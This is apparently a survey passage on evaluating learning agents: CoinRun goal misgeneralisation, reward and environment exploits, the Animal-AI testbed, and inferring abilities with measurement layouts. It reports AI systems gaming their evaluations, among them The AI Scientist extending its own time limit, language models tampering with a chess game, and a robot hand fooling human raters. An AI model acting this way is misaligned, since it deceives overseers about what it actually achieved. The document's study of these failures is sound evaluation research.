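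| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as starting from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

In the last and most surprising result, agents that had already learned to build shelters gained no head start when they had to build one around a cylinder. OpenAI pointed out that the agents could be seen moving objects precisely during hide-and-seek. It attributed the result to their skills being so entangled with one another that they were hard to reuse elsewhere. The tasks therefore measure how well an ability carries over, and a poor result does not prove that the agent lacked the ability in the original game.

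Baker and colleagues also tested agents from each stage of training. Those from the last stage did 20 per cent better at lock and return than those from the first. But agents got worse at object counting, which was meant to test object permanence. They did best at it in the first stage, before they had used any tools. An agent can therefore get better at hide-and-seek while losing an ability that the game seems to require.

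None of these tasks isolates box surfing. To test it directly, researchers could change the simulator so that agents can push themselves along only when touching the ground, then measure how often the seekers still get into the shelter.

### CoinRun: two goals that fit the same training

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. A program generates new levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin.

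In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach the end competently. When the researchers put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

Getting the coin and going right earned the same reward on every training level, so researchers could not tell from the training score whether the agent had learned to find and collect coins or only to go right. Moving the coin made it possible to tell. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended.

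Even an agent that ignores coins will run into some of them by accident, so the new score is easy to mistake for partial success. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a simple program that chose at random between moving right, moving right and up, and moving right and down.

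A gap of 3.63 percentage points over so many levels is unlikely to be luck, but it does not necessarily mean that the agent was looking for coins. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the agent survived longer because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one episode, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind it.

Armstrong and colleagues work with a company, Aligned AI, and were promoting its training method. Their system used unrewarded images from the new levels to produce two candidate goals, which matched "go right" and "get the coin". After a person chose the second, the agent trained further on the new levels and then collected 71.70 per cent of the coins. The method is proprietary, so this result is hard for others to check, but the comparison with the simple program does not depend on it.

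An agent that runs to the end of a level might be heading for the wall or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and went through every time. The agent had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest beside the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to it, but the actor kept moving right even as the estimate fell.

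When just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent was far more likely to go for the coin in the test. A later paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins placed anywhere. More variation was necessary in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in the top right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

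An agent that misses a moved coin may also simply be lost. To separate the two failures, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. The first supposes that the agent is pursuing some reward R, which may not be the intended one:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

The sum is over the possible rewards R, where p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take this path and η(R) is the weight given to R beforehand. The second explanation, p_dev(τ), is a similar sum over fixed rules of behaviour that have no goal. The case counts as goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little reward in the test and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average.

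In a small grid world, this measure gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to an agent that walked steadily to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the evidence for the CoinRun result comes from the agent's behaviour and from tests such as the permeable wall.

### Faults in the reward, the environment and the training levels

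Dharna and colleagues distinguish between exploiting a reward and exploiting an environment. An agent exploits a reward when it stays within the rules but the score does not capture what the designers wanted, as in CoastRunners. It exploits an environment when a bug or a missing restriction lets it avoid the challenge, even if the reward is reasonable, as with box surfing. The usual remedy is to change the reward in the first case and repair the environment in the second.

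In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, each agent controls one unit in a small battle from the strategy game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded agents for damaging enemies' health or shields. Some enemies have shields that recover over time, so the agents learned to let the shields recover and damage them again instead of killing the enemies.

In early experiments without such intermediate rewards, the agents exploited a flaw in the software. They left the area where the learning program controlled them, and the game's own computer player took over and fought competently for them. The reward rose, so the researchers thought training was going well until they looked at what the agents were doing.

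The two categories overlap, as Dharna and colleagues accept. The hide-and-seek designers stopped the endless running by changing both the arena and the reward, so that exploit could go in either category.

CoinRun fits neither category well, because its reward matched the intended goal and the agent did not use a bug. The problem was that every training level put the coin in the same place. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that exploits a badly chosen reward keeps scoring highly, while one that has learned the wrong goal scores poorly once the situation changes. A tester can therefore detect the CoinRun agent's failure by scoring it on levels where the coin is somewhere else, but would have to measure something other than the score to detect the failure in CoastRunners.

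### Exploits involving foundation models

Most of these agents began with no knowledge of games or of what people want from them. Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of text, images or video, have absorbed a good deal of human common sense. Dharna and colleagues argue that this knowledge does not eliminate such mistakes and can help an agent find exploits that weaker agents miss.

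In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) asked a language model to compare pairs of messages from the game NetHack and choose the one that suggested better play. They trained a second model to turn these preferences into a numerical reward, which they used to train an agent to play the game. One task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon. The agent also received 50 points from the environment for finding the Oracle.

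Klissarov and colleagues reported a success rate of about 30 per cent on a task where earlier methods had made no real progress without human demonstrations. Dharna and colleagues put it at 40 per cent. The agent succeeded by staying on the first level and looking for a monster called a yellow mold. Eating one makes the player's character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance at random. Sooner or later, a monster next to the agent would look like the Oracle, and the environment would record a success. So neither figure shows that the agent could fight, explore and survive well enough to get deep into the dungeon.

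The researchers discovered this by examining the agent's play. They call the wider problem misalignment by composition, because a sensible reward from the language model and a sensible reward from the task produced unwanted behaviour when combined. A reward based on the language model's knowledge did not prevent the exploit. But the language model did not play the game or choose the exploit, so the case is little evidence of what a language model would do as the player.

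In another case, OpenAI researchers trained a foundation model on videos of people playing the building game Minecraft, then trained it further by reinforcement learning. The model learned to click on an item in the recipe book and close the inventory at a particular moment, so that the item appeared among its possessions although the model had not made it. The model was rewarded for the item but could not use it to make anything else, so it failed to progress to better tools.

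A version trained only on the first few minutes of human play avoided this exploit. The researchers suspected it had learned the basic steps of gathering and crafting more firmly. Knowledge from human play can therefore protect against an exploit, but only if it covers the part of the task where the exploit occurs.

Language models also exploit their surroundings when they act directly. Dharna and colleagues describe The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to run machine-learning experiments. When one experiment hit its time limit, the system edited the code to extend the limit from two hours to four instead of making the experiment faster. Language models have also tampered with a chess game that researchers had asked them to win.

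### When an unforeseen solution shows real ability

An unexpected strategy is not necessarily an exploit. In Go, for example, the rules fully define winning, so a surprising way to win is still good play. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that broke so sharply with conventional teaching that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped to win the game, and Go players have since studied the program's ideas.

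Box surfing can be defended on similar grounds. Quanta Magazine presented it in 2019 as an example of agents using tools in ways their programmers had not anticipated. The seekers had discovered a regularity in their world and used it, along with a ramp and a box, to reach the shelter. A person living under the same physical laws would presumably surf on boxes too. If the test is meant to measure whether agents can learn and use the physics of an unfamiliar environment, box surfing is a success. But it is poor evidence that they understand how real boxes move, because the trick depends on a force that does not act on real boxes.

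The CoastRunners agent also had real abilities, since it had to control the boat and time its turns to keep hitting the targets. Its score was good evidence that the learning method could maximise an arbitrary score. But OpenAI had put the game in a benchmark for racing, and the score was not a valid measure of racing ability.

In CoinRun, it is even less clear that the agent made a mistake, because nothing in its training favoured the coin over the right-hand end of the level. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training did not determine whether the agent should follow colour or shape, so either choice would be a failure only if the designers had intended the other. But the training score does not support a designer's claim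 that the agent can find lines.

### Watching play, moving the cue and auditing top scores

Watching the agent play is the easiest check, and it would have exposed the circling boat at once. It also revealed the StarCraft agents that relied on the game to fight their battles. Testers should watch some episodes chosen at random, because the best or most entertaining ones may not show what the agent usually does. They should also record the intended result separately from the reward, such as whether the boat finished or how deep the NetHack player went.

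Observers can still be fooled. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned from people who judged short video clips of its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues to help people judge depth. Observers also cannot tell just by watching whether an agent on the original CoinRun levels is seeking the coin or going right, or whether an agent understands object permanence or has only learned where to turn.

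In such cases, the tester has to list the features that always accompanied success in training, such as the coin, the wall and the right-hand side of the level, and then move them apart one at a time. The tester also has to compare the result with a baseline that ignores the cue being moved, like the simple program that Armstrong and colleagues ran. Some of the altered levels should be kept for testing only, even if training on them might produce a better agent.

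When an agent scores unusually high, the tester should replay the episodes that produced the score, look for repeated rewards or strange states of the game, and run the agent again after repairing any flaw. The tester should do the same when an agent suddenly succeeds where every earlier method has failed, as on the Oracle task.

When the environment is a trained model, the audit should include the original game. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the shooting game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, but these do not work in the real game. Such an audit would not have caught the CoinRun agent, because its training score was no higher than a good player's.

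## Animal-AI: animal psychology experiments rebuilt as a game

Researchers in Britain and Spain designed Animal-AI to test particular abilities, whereas Atari, CoastRunners and NetHack began as games, and researchers had to work out afterwards which abilities the scores reflected. Animal-AI rebuilds many of the experiments that psychologists have refined over about a century to study what animals remember, infer and predict. An AI agent takes the animal's place in a simulated arena. Animal-AI was released in 2019 and described that year in a paper titled *The Animal-AI Environment*. A 2025 paper with the same title describes an expanded version.

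Psychologists can't ask an animal what it knows, so they usually put food where the animal can reach it only by using a particular ability. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual precautions. The experimenter removes cues that would give the answer away, such as a scent trail in a maze, and varies the set-up so that an animal cannot succeed by repeating a learned series of movements. Often only the first attempt counts. Psychologists take for granted that the animal can already move about and recognise objects, and that it wants food, but Animal-AI has to test for these things too because an AI agent may lack any of them.

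### The arena and the agent

The arena is a fenced square, 40 units on each side, and the agent is a ball one unit across. In the newer version, the agent looks like a hedgehog, panda or pig, to appeal to children. A commercial game engine, Unity, simulates Newtonian physics, including gravity, friction, air resistance and collisions.

At each step the agent chooses one of nine actions. It can push itself forwards, backwards or neither, while turning six degrees left, six degrees right or not at all. It cannot jump or grasp anything, but it can push a loose object by running into it. It sees the arena from its own position, as a picture whose resolution the researcher chooses. The researcher can replace the picture with rays, lines that fan out from the agent and give the type and distance of the object each one hits, so that the agent does not have to learn to recognise food from coloured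 pixels.

The researcher furnishes the arena with opaque or transparent walls, ramps, tunnels, boxes and blocks, some of them shaped like hooks. Food takes the form of coloured balls, and larger balls are worth more. A yellow ball adds reward and lets the episode continue, while a green one adds reward and ends it. Red balls and red patches of floor cost the agent points and also end the episode. The total reward is

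R = Σ r − n/T

where the sum runs over the gains and losses r from everything the agent touches, n is the number of steps it has used and T is the number allowed. An agent that uses all its time therefore loses one point. This small, steady loss plays the part of hunger, since laboratories often withhold food before an experiment so that the animals will go for it quickly. An agent passes a task if its total is above a threshold, which usually means that it must collect as much food as possible in the time.

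Two further controls make it easier to copy animal experiments. The researcher can freeze the agent at the start, so that it has to watch an event before it can move. The researcher can also turn off the lights, which replaces the agent's view with a black image.

### Ten levels of hidden tasks

The Animal-AI testbed has ten levels of 30 tasks each. Each task has three variants that differ in details such as the agent's starting position or the size of the food, which makes 900 in total.

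| Level | What the agent has to do | Related animal experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Reach food in an open arena | None, since psychologists assume that an animal can feed itself |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the better of several visible rewards | Y-shaped mazes, delayed gratification |
| 3. Static obstacles | Go round or over walls and ramps | Detours, escape boxes |
| 4. Avoidance | Reach food without touching harmful zones | Y-shaped mazes |
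| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | Work out where unseen food must be, or knock food off a support | Mazes with several arms |
| 6. Generalisation | Solve earlier tasks with new colours or shapes | Control conditions in many experiments |
| 7. Internal modelling | Solve earlier tasks while the lights go on and off | Mazes in the dark |
| 8. Object permanence and working memory | Find food that has moved out of sight | Hiding tasks for primates and chicks |
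| 9. Numerosity | Choose the larger quantity of food | Number discrimination |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Use blocks to obtain food that is out of reach | Trap tubes, string-pulling |

The organisers first used the testbed in a 2019 competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, in which about 60 teams had four months to train an agent. The teams could build any training tasks they liked from the arena and all its objects. They could not see the tests, but they knew that animals could solve them and that the tests would contain no unfamiliar objects. When a team submitted an agent to the organisers' server, it learned only how many tests the agent had passed.

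Keeping the tasks secret let the organisers measure how an agent copes with a problem it has not met before, as psychologists do with animals. A small experiment in the 2019 paper *The Animal-AI Environment* shows how much this matters. One agent trained on randomly generated mazes with a two-by-two layout. It then solved 99 per cent of mazes of that kind, 78 per cent of three-by-three mazes, 55 per cent of irregular ones and 41 per cent of circular ones. A second agent, trained among randomly placed walls but never in a maze, solved 64, 70, 53 and 39 per cent of the same four kinds. The first agent's lead fell from 35 percentage points on the familiar mazes to two on the circular ones, so most of what it had learned applied only to mazes like those in its training.

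The organisers published all 900 tasks after the competition, and Crosby and colleagues acknowledged that the tasks could no longer serve as hidden tests. Anyone who reports a score on them now also has to report what the agent trained on.

### Food in the dark and the trap tube

One task from level 8 begins with a green ball in the middle of a red zone, where the agent can see it but cannot safely go. The lights then go out, and the ball rolls out of sight behind a wall on the left before they come back on. To pass, the agent has to go round the wall, keep off the red floor and touch the ball before time runs out.

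The task is meant to test object permanence. An agent that has it should look for the missing ball in a place that could hide it. But an agent could also pass by always turning left, or by looking behind walls whenever no food is in view, whether or not it remembers the ball. Variants that change only the starting position or the size of the ball might not expose either habit.

A tester could identify an agent that searches behind every wall by adding a second wall too small to hide the ball. Experimenters have used the same method with chicks a few days old, which look for an object they have become attached to. O-PIAAGETS, a later set of object-permanence tasks for the same arena, uses this kind of variation much more extensively.

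The trap tube task, from level 10, is meant to test causal reasoning. In the laboratory version, an animal has to get food out of a tube without letting it fall into a trap inside the tube. In the Animal-AI version, the food sits between two blocks, near a red zone. If the agent pushes the right block, the food ends up in the red zone, where the agent cannot fetch it without ending the episode. If it pushes the left block, the food stays out of the red zone, and the agent then has to drive over and collect it.

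An agent that can predict the effect of each push will choose the left block. An agent that picks a block at random but does everything else correctly will pass all three variants one time in eight. An agent might also have learned to prefer the left, or to stay as far as possible from anything red.

Psychologists test for such habits by turning the trap upside down so it can no longer catch the food. An animal that understands the trap should stop avoiding it. But Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues point out in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) that adult humans sometimes keep avoiding the harmless trap, although they know that things do not fall upwards. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence that the subject doesn't understand the trap. A fairer test in Animal-AI would move the red zone to the other side, so that the correct block changes too.

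### What an agent can pass by following colours

Crosby and colleagues wrote a very simple program to compare with the competition entries. It adds up the colours in the left and right halves of the picture, then steers towards the colours of food and away from the colours of harmful things. It has no memory and no representation of objects. The table shows the percentage of tasks it passed in eight of the testbed's twelve categories. The other two columns cover only the entries that beat it overall.

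| Category | Colour follower | Average of better entries | Best of better entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-shaped mazes | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Numerosity | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Support and gravity | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
| Delayed gratification | 32.1 | 29.0 | 50.0 |
| Internal models | 28.9 | 40.5 | 57.8 |
| Detours | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Object permanence | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Tool use | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |

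The first column helps interpret the other two. In the numerosity tasks, the colour-following program did as well as the average of the better entries, probably because more food fills more of the picture with the colour of food. An agent can therefore choose the larger quantity without counting or even separating one ball from another. The designers gave each kind of object a fixed colour to make the tests easier, which also made this shortcut possible. A score of 25.6 per cent on object permanence is lower than any of the entries' numerosity scores in the table, but it is better evidence of an ability, because the colour-following program passed none of the object-permanence tasks.

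Poor vision can also make an agent seem to lack an ability. In the tasks on support and gravity, the better entries did worse on average than the colour follower. Crosby and colleagues watched the agents play and found that many did not recognise food in the top half of the picture, presumably because they had trained with food on the ground. Anyone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the agents did not understand how things fall.

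Denys Makoviichuk developed the winning agent, Trrrrr, by repeatedly building training arenas, watching how the agent behaved and adjusting its training. Trrrrr received a small extra reward for moving upwards, because ramps were often useful. Like the shaping rewards in CoastRunners, this could distract the agent from its task. When food had dropped into a hole in one task, Voudouris and colleagues saw Trrrrr circling on a large ramp instead of looking for the food. The runner-up, ironbar, also failed that task but did better than Trrrrr on two tasks that needed a ramp.

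### Children against the competition's agents

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) put human performance on the tests at close to 100 per cent. Voudouris and colleagues tested children aged 6 to 10, using an online game made from four randomly chosen tasks from each level. The children watched a two-minute video and practised with the arrow keys, and they had twice as long for each task as the AI agents. Of the 59 who finished all 40 tasks, the analysis kept the 52 who had passed at least two of the four food-retrieval tasks. A similar rule left 30 of the competition's agents.

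The children earned 61 per cent of the available points on average, and the agents earned 34 per cent. At least six children solved each task, but the children's average was below the average pass mark.

The agents and children did not differ significantly on food retrieval or preferences. For each level, Voudouris and colleagues calculated the probability that a randomly chosen agent would outscore a randomly chosen child, counting a tie as half. It was 43 per cent for preferences, 5 per cent for object permanence and 3 per cent for static obstacles. It rose to 25 per cent for causal reasoning, but only because the children did badly there too.

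Some of the agents' failures suggest that they relied on shortcuts. The agents did much worse on a simple food-retrieval task when the walls, floor and ceiling had unusual colours, which should make no difference to an agent that knows how to find food. Trrrrr could get round a Y-shaped fence when the food was inside the Y, but not when the agent and the food had changed places. Both top agents also drove into a transparent wall and kept pushing towards the food they could see through it.

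Trrrrr and ironbar scored almost the same overall, with 48.8 and 49.0 per cent of the available points, which put both at the 22nd percentile of the children. Their results on individual levels were very different. On food retrieval, ironbar was at the 97th percentile and Trrrrr at the 46th. On object permanence, ironbar was at the 25th and Trrrrr at the lowest. Two tasks required the agent to give up an immediate reward for a larger one later, and each agent passed the one that the other failed. If either had a general ability to wait, it should have passed both.

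The children's scores also depended on more than the abilities in the table. Ten-year-olds did not do significantly better than six-year-olds, which would be surprising if the test measured only reasoning. Voudouris and colleagues sorted the children into two groups by their pattern of scores, and the groups matched how often the children played joystick-controlled games more closely than their age.

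The string-pulling tasks are an even clearer example. Infants can solve a real version at about 42 weeks old, yet these much older children mostly failed the simulated one. The agent cannot pull, so it must back into the hook or turn away from the food and push, and the hook is too large to see all at once. A child could therefore fail the task despite understanding how a hook moves food.

### Dreamer-v3 and a rule follower

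In 2025, *The Animal-AI Environment* added four agents to the comparison and tested them on all 900 tasks. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method. Dreamer-v3 is a more recent one that learns to predict how its environment will change and uses the predictions to improve its play. The other two agents did not learn; one followed hand-written rules and the other acted at random.

The paper used a statistical model to estimate each agent's odds of passing (passes per failure) relative to the random agent's. The children's results come from all 59 who finished the 40 tasks. Places are out of 64.

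| Player | Practice on the test tasks | Odds relative to random | Place in the competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 6 to 10 | None | 47.2 | Not ranked |
| Trrrrr | None | 22.1 | 1st |
| ironbar | None | 21.9 | 2nd |
| Dreamer-v3 | One variant of every task | 6.5 | Would have been 25th |
| Rule follower | None | 6.2 | Would have been 27th |
| Random agent | None | 1.0 | Would have been 60th |
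| PPO | One variant of every task | 0.6 | Would have been 61st |

The children's odds of passing were 47 times the random agent's, which the paper describes as being 47 times more likely than chance to pass. The ratio of probabilities is smaller. According to the model, the random agent's odds on the first level are about 0.048, which is a 4.6 per cent chance of passing. Multiplying those odds by 47.2 gives the children odds of 2.28, or a 70 per cent chance, which is about 15 times as high. The model also assumes that the gap between any two players is the same on every level, but Trrrrr and ironbar did better than the children on food retrieval.

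The rule follower sensed the arena with rays and had almost no memory of it. In a simpler experiment in the same paper, its rules were to head for any food it detected and, when stuck, to move forwards while turning left or right at random. Such an agent would have finished only two places behind Dreamer-v3, so an agent can reach the middle of the ranking without object permanence, counting or causal reasoning. Dreamer-v3's total is therefore not evidence that it has any of these abilities.

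Even a score on a single level can mislead in this way. The rule follower did fairly well on internal modelling, where the lights go on and off and the agent is supposed to keep track of the arena in the dark. In another experiment, a version of the rule follower repeated its last action whenever it detected nothing. An agent with that rule would keep moving towards food it was already approaching when the lights went out, and otherwise it could wait for the lights to come back on.

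Dreamer-v3 may not have learned the same rules. In the experiment just mentioned, the agent had to press a button to release food, and only the colour showed which side of the button to press. The rule follower's rays could not detect the colour, and it did no better than chance by the paper's strictest comparison. Dreamer-v3 learned to press the button after two million steps of practice on that one task, and did better still when its starting point was close to the button at first and moved further away in stages. On the testbed, it had to divide 25 million steps among 300 arenas. The two agents may therefore have different strengths despite their near tie, particularly as the rule follower had rays while Dreamer-v3 had to learn from a picture of 64 by 64 pixels.

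The unequal training makes the ranking even harder to interpret. Dreamer-v3 and PPO had practised on a third of the exact arenas in the test and on close relatives of the rest, whereas the developers of Trrrrr and ironbar had never seen any of the test arenas. Despite this advantage, the two newer agents finished far behind. The two winners also used customised forms of PPO, so agents using the same basic method came first, second and 61st. The amount of practice does not explain the gap, since ironbar trained for 20 million steps and the PPO agent in 61st place for 25 million.

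The winners differed from the lower-ranked agents in network design, image resolution and, above all, the training arenas their developers had built. The 2019 paper had warned that a result in Animal-AI reflects both the algorithm and its training arenas, so the low rankings of Dreamer-v3 and PPO are weak evidence about what either method could do with better training.

### Language models in the arena

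*A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in the arena without training them for it. Each model attempted the children's 40 tasks three times, for a total of 12 attempts per level.

The harness gave the model a picture of the arena and the agent's remaining health, which falls with time and rises with food. The model replied with a short script written with three commands. "Go" moved the agent a given distance, "Turn" rotated it by a given angle, and "Think" let the model write down its reasoning. After the script ran, the model received a new picture along with everything it had seen and written earlier in the episode. It could send at most 30 scripts.

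The models passed some tasks on the first two levels and a few on levels 5, 6 and 8. They did not beat the ten best competition entries on any level, and the children beat them on all ten levels. Mecattaf and colleagues then repeated the first three levels with a worked example of a simple arena added to the instructions, but this made no consistent difference. GPT-4o improved on two levels, while Gemini got worse on two. Because each level had only four different tasks, a change on one of them could move a model's pass rate by 25 percentage points.

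Mecattaf and colleagues concluded that the models may lack physical common sense that children have, but the harness made it hard to tell. Children and competition agents could correct their course at every step, while a model received no new observations until its script had finished. If it turned all the way round in one script, it could miss food that it had faced halfway through the turn. Models often lined up with the food and narrowly missed it. Their instructions were not to turn by less than 25 degrees, although the arena allows turns of six degrees. With a single 25-degree turn, a model could easily end up 12 degrees off course, which would take it about four units to one side over a distance of 20 units. It could correct this by combining a larger turn with a smaller one the other way, but that used up scripts.

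In other ways the harness made the tasks easier. The model had instructions telling it that transparent walls block the way, that ramps can be climbed, that food might be behind the agent, and that it should use what it had learned about the arena if the lights went out. An animal or a competition agent has to work these things out, whereas a language model that goes round a transparent wall may only be following instructions.

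These three models are now more than two years old, and the newer evidence comes from related tests. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2025) presented classic tests of animal cognition as text and pictures, and found that the leading models of the time scored close to chance on several of them. In CheeseBench, Bugaud (2026) gave language models rodent experiments drawn in text characters, with no examples to learn from. Models that anyone can download scored well below the approximate figures for rodents, but the best proprietary models reached those figures. The 2024 results are therefore a poor guide to current models, at least on tasks that can be set out as text.

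A text map also removes most of the difficulty of seeing and steering that real rodents and Animal-AI agents face. Anthropic's tests of its models as robot controllers bring that difficulty back. With ready-made programs to handle movement and vision, newer models could navigate simple environments, but they still failed when a task required a stable memory of the space or keeping track of their own position in it. Since these failures persisted despite help with steering, poor control may not fully explain the failures in Animal-AI either.

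### Control tasks and confounds

Animal-AI makes it unusually easy to investigate such doubts. A short text file sets the position, size and colour of everything in an arena, and a companion program can generate thousands of variations from it. If an agent fails to find hidden food even though it can reach food in plain view, a researcher can widen the path or remove the time limit and see which change helps. The researcher can also record the agent's movements to see whether it searched behind the right wall and ran out of time or never searched. Researchers can reset a trained agent after each attempt, so it can face the same task for the first time thousands of times, which is impossible with an animal.

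Children and machines can also take the same test. Without the children's results, a researcher might have attributed the agents' near-zero scores on string-pulling simply to a lack of causal reasoning. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because agents in the competition received their own speed as numbers, while children had to work it out from the screen. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that this helped Trrrrr and ironbar beat the children at some tasks in the dark. The children had the advantage of being able to learn from one task to the next.

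An agent's steering and vision affect almost every score. The food-retrieval level is only a rough control for this, since an agent that can cross an open floor may still be unable to line up a block and push it straight. The pass mark also makes it harder to tell why an agent failed, because a careful agent that runs out of time gets the same result as a hasty one that wanders at random. Ability profiles, which estimate several abilities at once from many tasks, are meant to separate these causes.

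The arena is also simple, with no liquids, ropes, soft objects or other agents, and the agent has no hands. An experimenter working with animals can stop a trial as soon as the animal has chosen, but in Animal-AI the layout has to enforce the choice, for instance with raised platforms that the agent cannot climb back onto. The simplicity keeps distractions out of the tests and lets small research teams run them on ordinary computers. It also means that an agent could master all 900 tasks after meeting only a few kinds of object, nearly always in the same colours.

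## Measurement layouts: inferring separate abilities from Animal-AI scores

An Animal-AI agent that fails to find food behind a wall may lack object permanence, or it may have poor sight, forget which wall the food went behind, or fall off a ramp on the way. To find out which, the tester has to compare the agent's results across many tasks that require these abilities to different degrees.

Burden and colleagues developed a statistical method for inferring separate abilities from an agent's scores. In their example, food is behind one of three walls and the agent has to cross ramps to reach it. An agent that fails this task but passes other tasks with difficult routes, and others that strain its memory, probably lacks object permanence. They call this kind of inference triangulation and the model that performs it a measurement layout.

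A measurement layout is a kind of Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities affect the probability of others. Some quantities describe the task, such as the distance to the food, and the tester knows them in advance. Others make up the agent's cognitive profile, which the tester has to infer. The profile consists of abilities, biases such as a preference for turning left, and a noise level that covers whatever the rest of the network can't explain. The arrows all eventually lead to the observable result, which is whether the agent passed.

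### From task demands to a chance of success

Each arrow has a formula. As a simplified example, suppose that reaching visible food takes only navigation and sight:

chance of success = σ(navigation − distance) × σ(vision − smallness)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 when x is zero and approaches 1 as x rises and 0 as x falls. Distance and smallness are the task demands, and the margin is the ability minus the matching demand. If an agent has a margin of 1.0 for navigation and 0.5 for vision, the two factors are about 0.73 and 0.62, and its chance of success is their product, about 0.45.

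An ability is measured in the same unit as the demand subtracted from it. If the tester measures distance in metres, a navigation ability of 20 metres means the agent completes a 20-metre journey half the time, nearly always completes much shorter ones and nearly always fails at much longer ones.

The formula multiplies the two factors because the agent has to both see the food and reach it, and being very good at one does not make up for being bad at the other. With margins of 5 for navigation and −3 for vision, the product gives about a 5 per cent chance of success. Averaging the margins would give a margin of 1 and a 73 per cent chance, even though the agent can hardly see the food. An average or a sum suits tasks where one ability can make up for another. The tester has to decide which kind of task it is, and a wrong decision will distort the whole profile.

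The layout that Burden and colleagues used for the Animal-AI competition adds three things to this example. Food behind the agent counts as up to half as far away again, because the agent has to turn round. A left or right bias raises the navigation margin when the food is on the preferred side and lowers it on the other. Finally, the noise level n mixes the prediction with a constant c that takes no account of the task's demands:

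(1 − n) × prediction + n × c

### Working backwards from results

These formulas predict an agent's results from its profile. When the profile is unknown, the method infers it from the results using Bayes' rule, which makes a profile more probable the better it predicts those results.

In a hypothetical test, an agent fails to reach small, distant food, where the navigation and vision demands are both 2. The agent could be a good navigator with poor sight (navigation 3, vision 1) or a poor navigator with good sight (navigation 1, vision 3). Under the simplified formula, either agent would have a 20 per cent chance of success, so we can't tell from the failure which one it is.

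The agent then reaches large food at the same distance (distance 2, smallness 0), but fails to find small food close by (distance 0, smallness 2). A good navigator with poor sight would produce this pair of results 40 per cent of the time, and a poor navigator with good sight 12 per cent. If the two profiles seemed equally likely before, the first now has a probability of about 77 per cent. Three such pairs would raise it to 97 per cent.

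In practice, the abilities can take any value within a range, so there are too many profiles to check one by one. Burden and colleagues used PyMC, a program for this kind of inference, to draw a large sample of profiles in proportion to their probability. The average of the sample gives an estimate of each ability, and its spread shows how certain the estimate is. A wide spread means the agent attempted too few suitable tasks or the layout leaves out something important.

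The tester can then put the estimated profile and the demands of a new task into the same formulas to predict whether the agent will pass. The tester can check the method by leaving some results out of the estimate and seeing how well the profile predicts them.

### One subject instead of a population

Psychologists usually estimate abilities by comparing many people. In factor analysis, they look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, and treat each group as a sign of an underlying factor. In item response theory, they estimate each question's difficulty and each person's ability together, based on which questions each person answers correctly. With either method, adding new subjects can change the estimates.

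This matters little for human populations because they are fairly stable, but developers constantly replace AI systems. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) cites two factor analyses of language models that came out within months of each other and found different factors.

A measurement layout bases difficulty on properties of the task itself, such as the distance to the food, so it can profile a single agent. But it needs many varied tasks, as animal research does when only a few subjects are available.

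In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 agents with known abilities and tried to recover those abilities from the agents' results. Their layout includes a constant that shifts an agent's chances on every task. Raising all the abilities by one and lowering the constant by one leaves every prediction unchanged, so one agent's results can't determine both the abilities and the constant.

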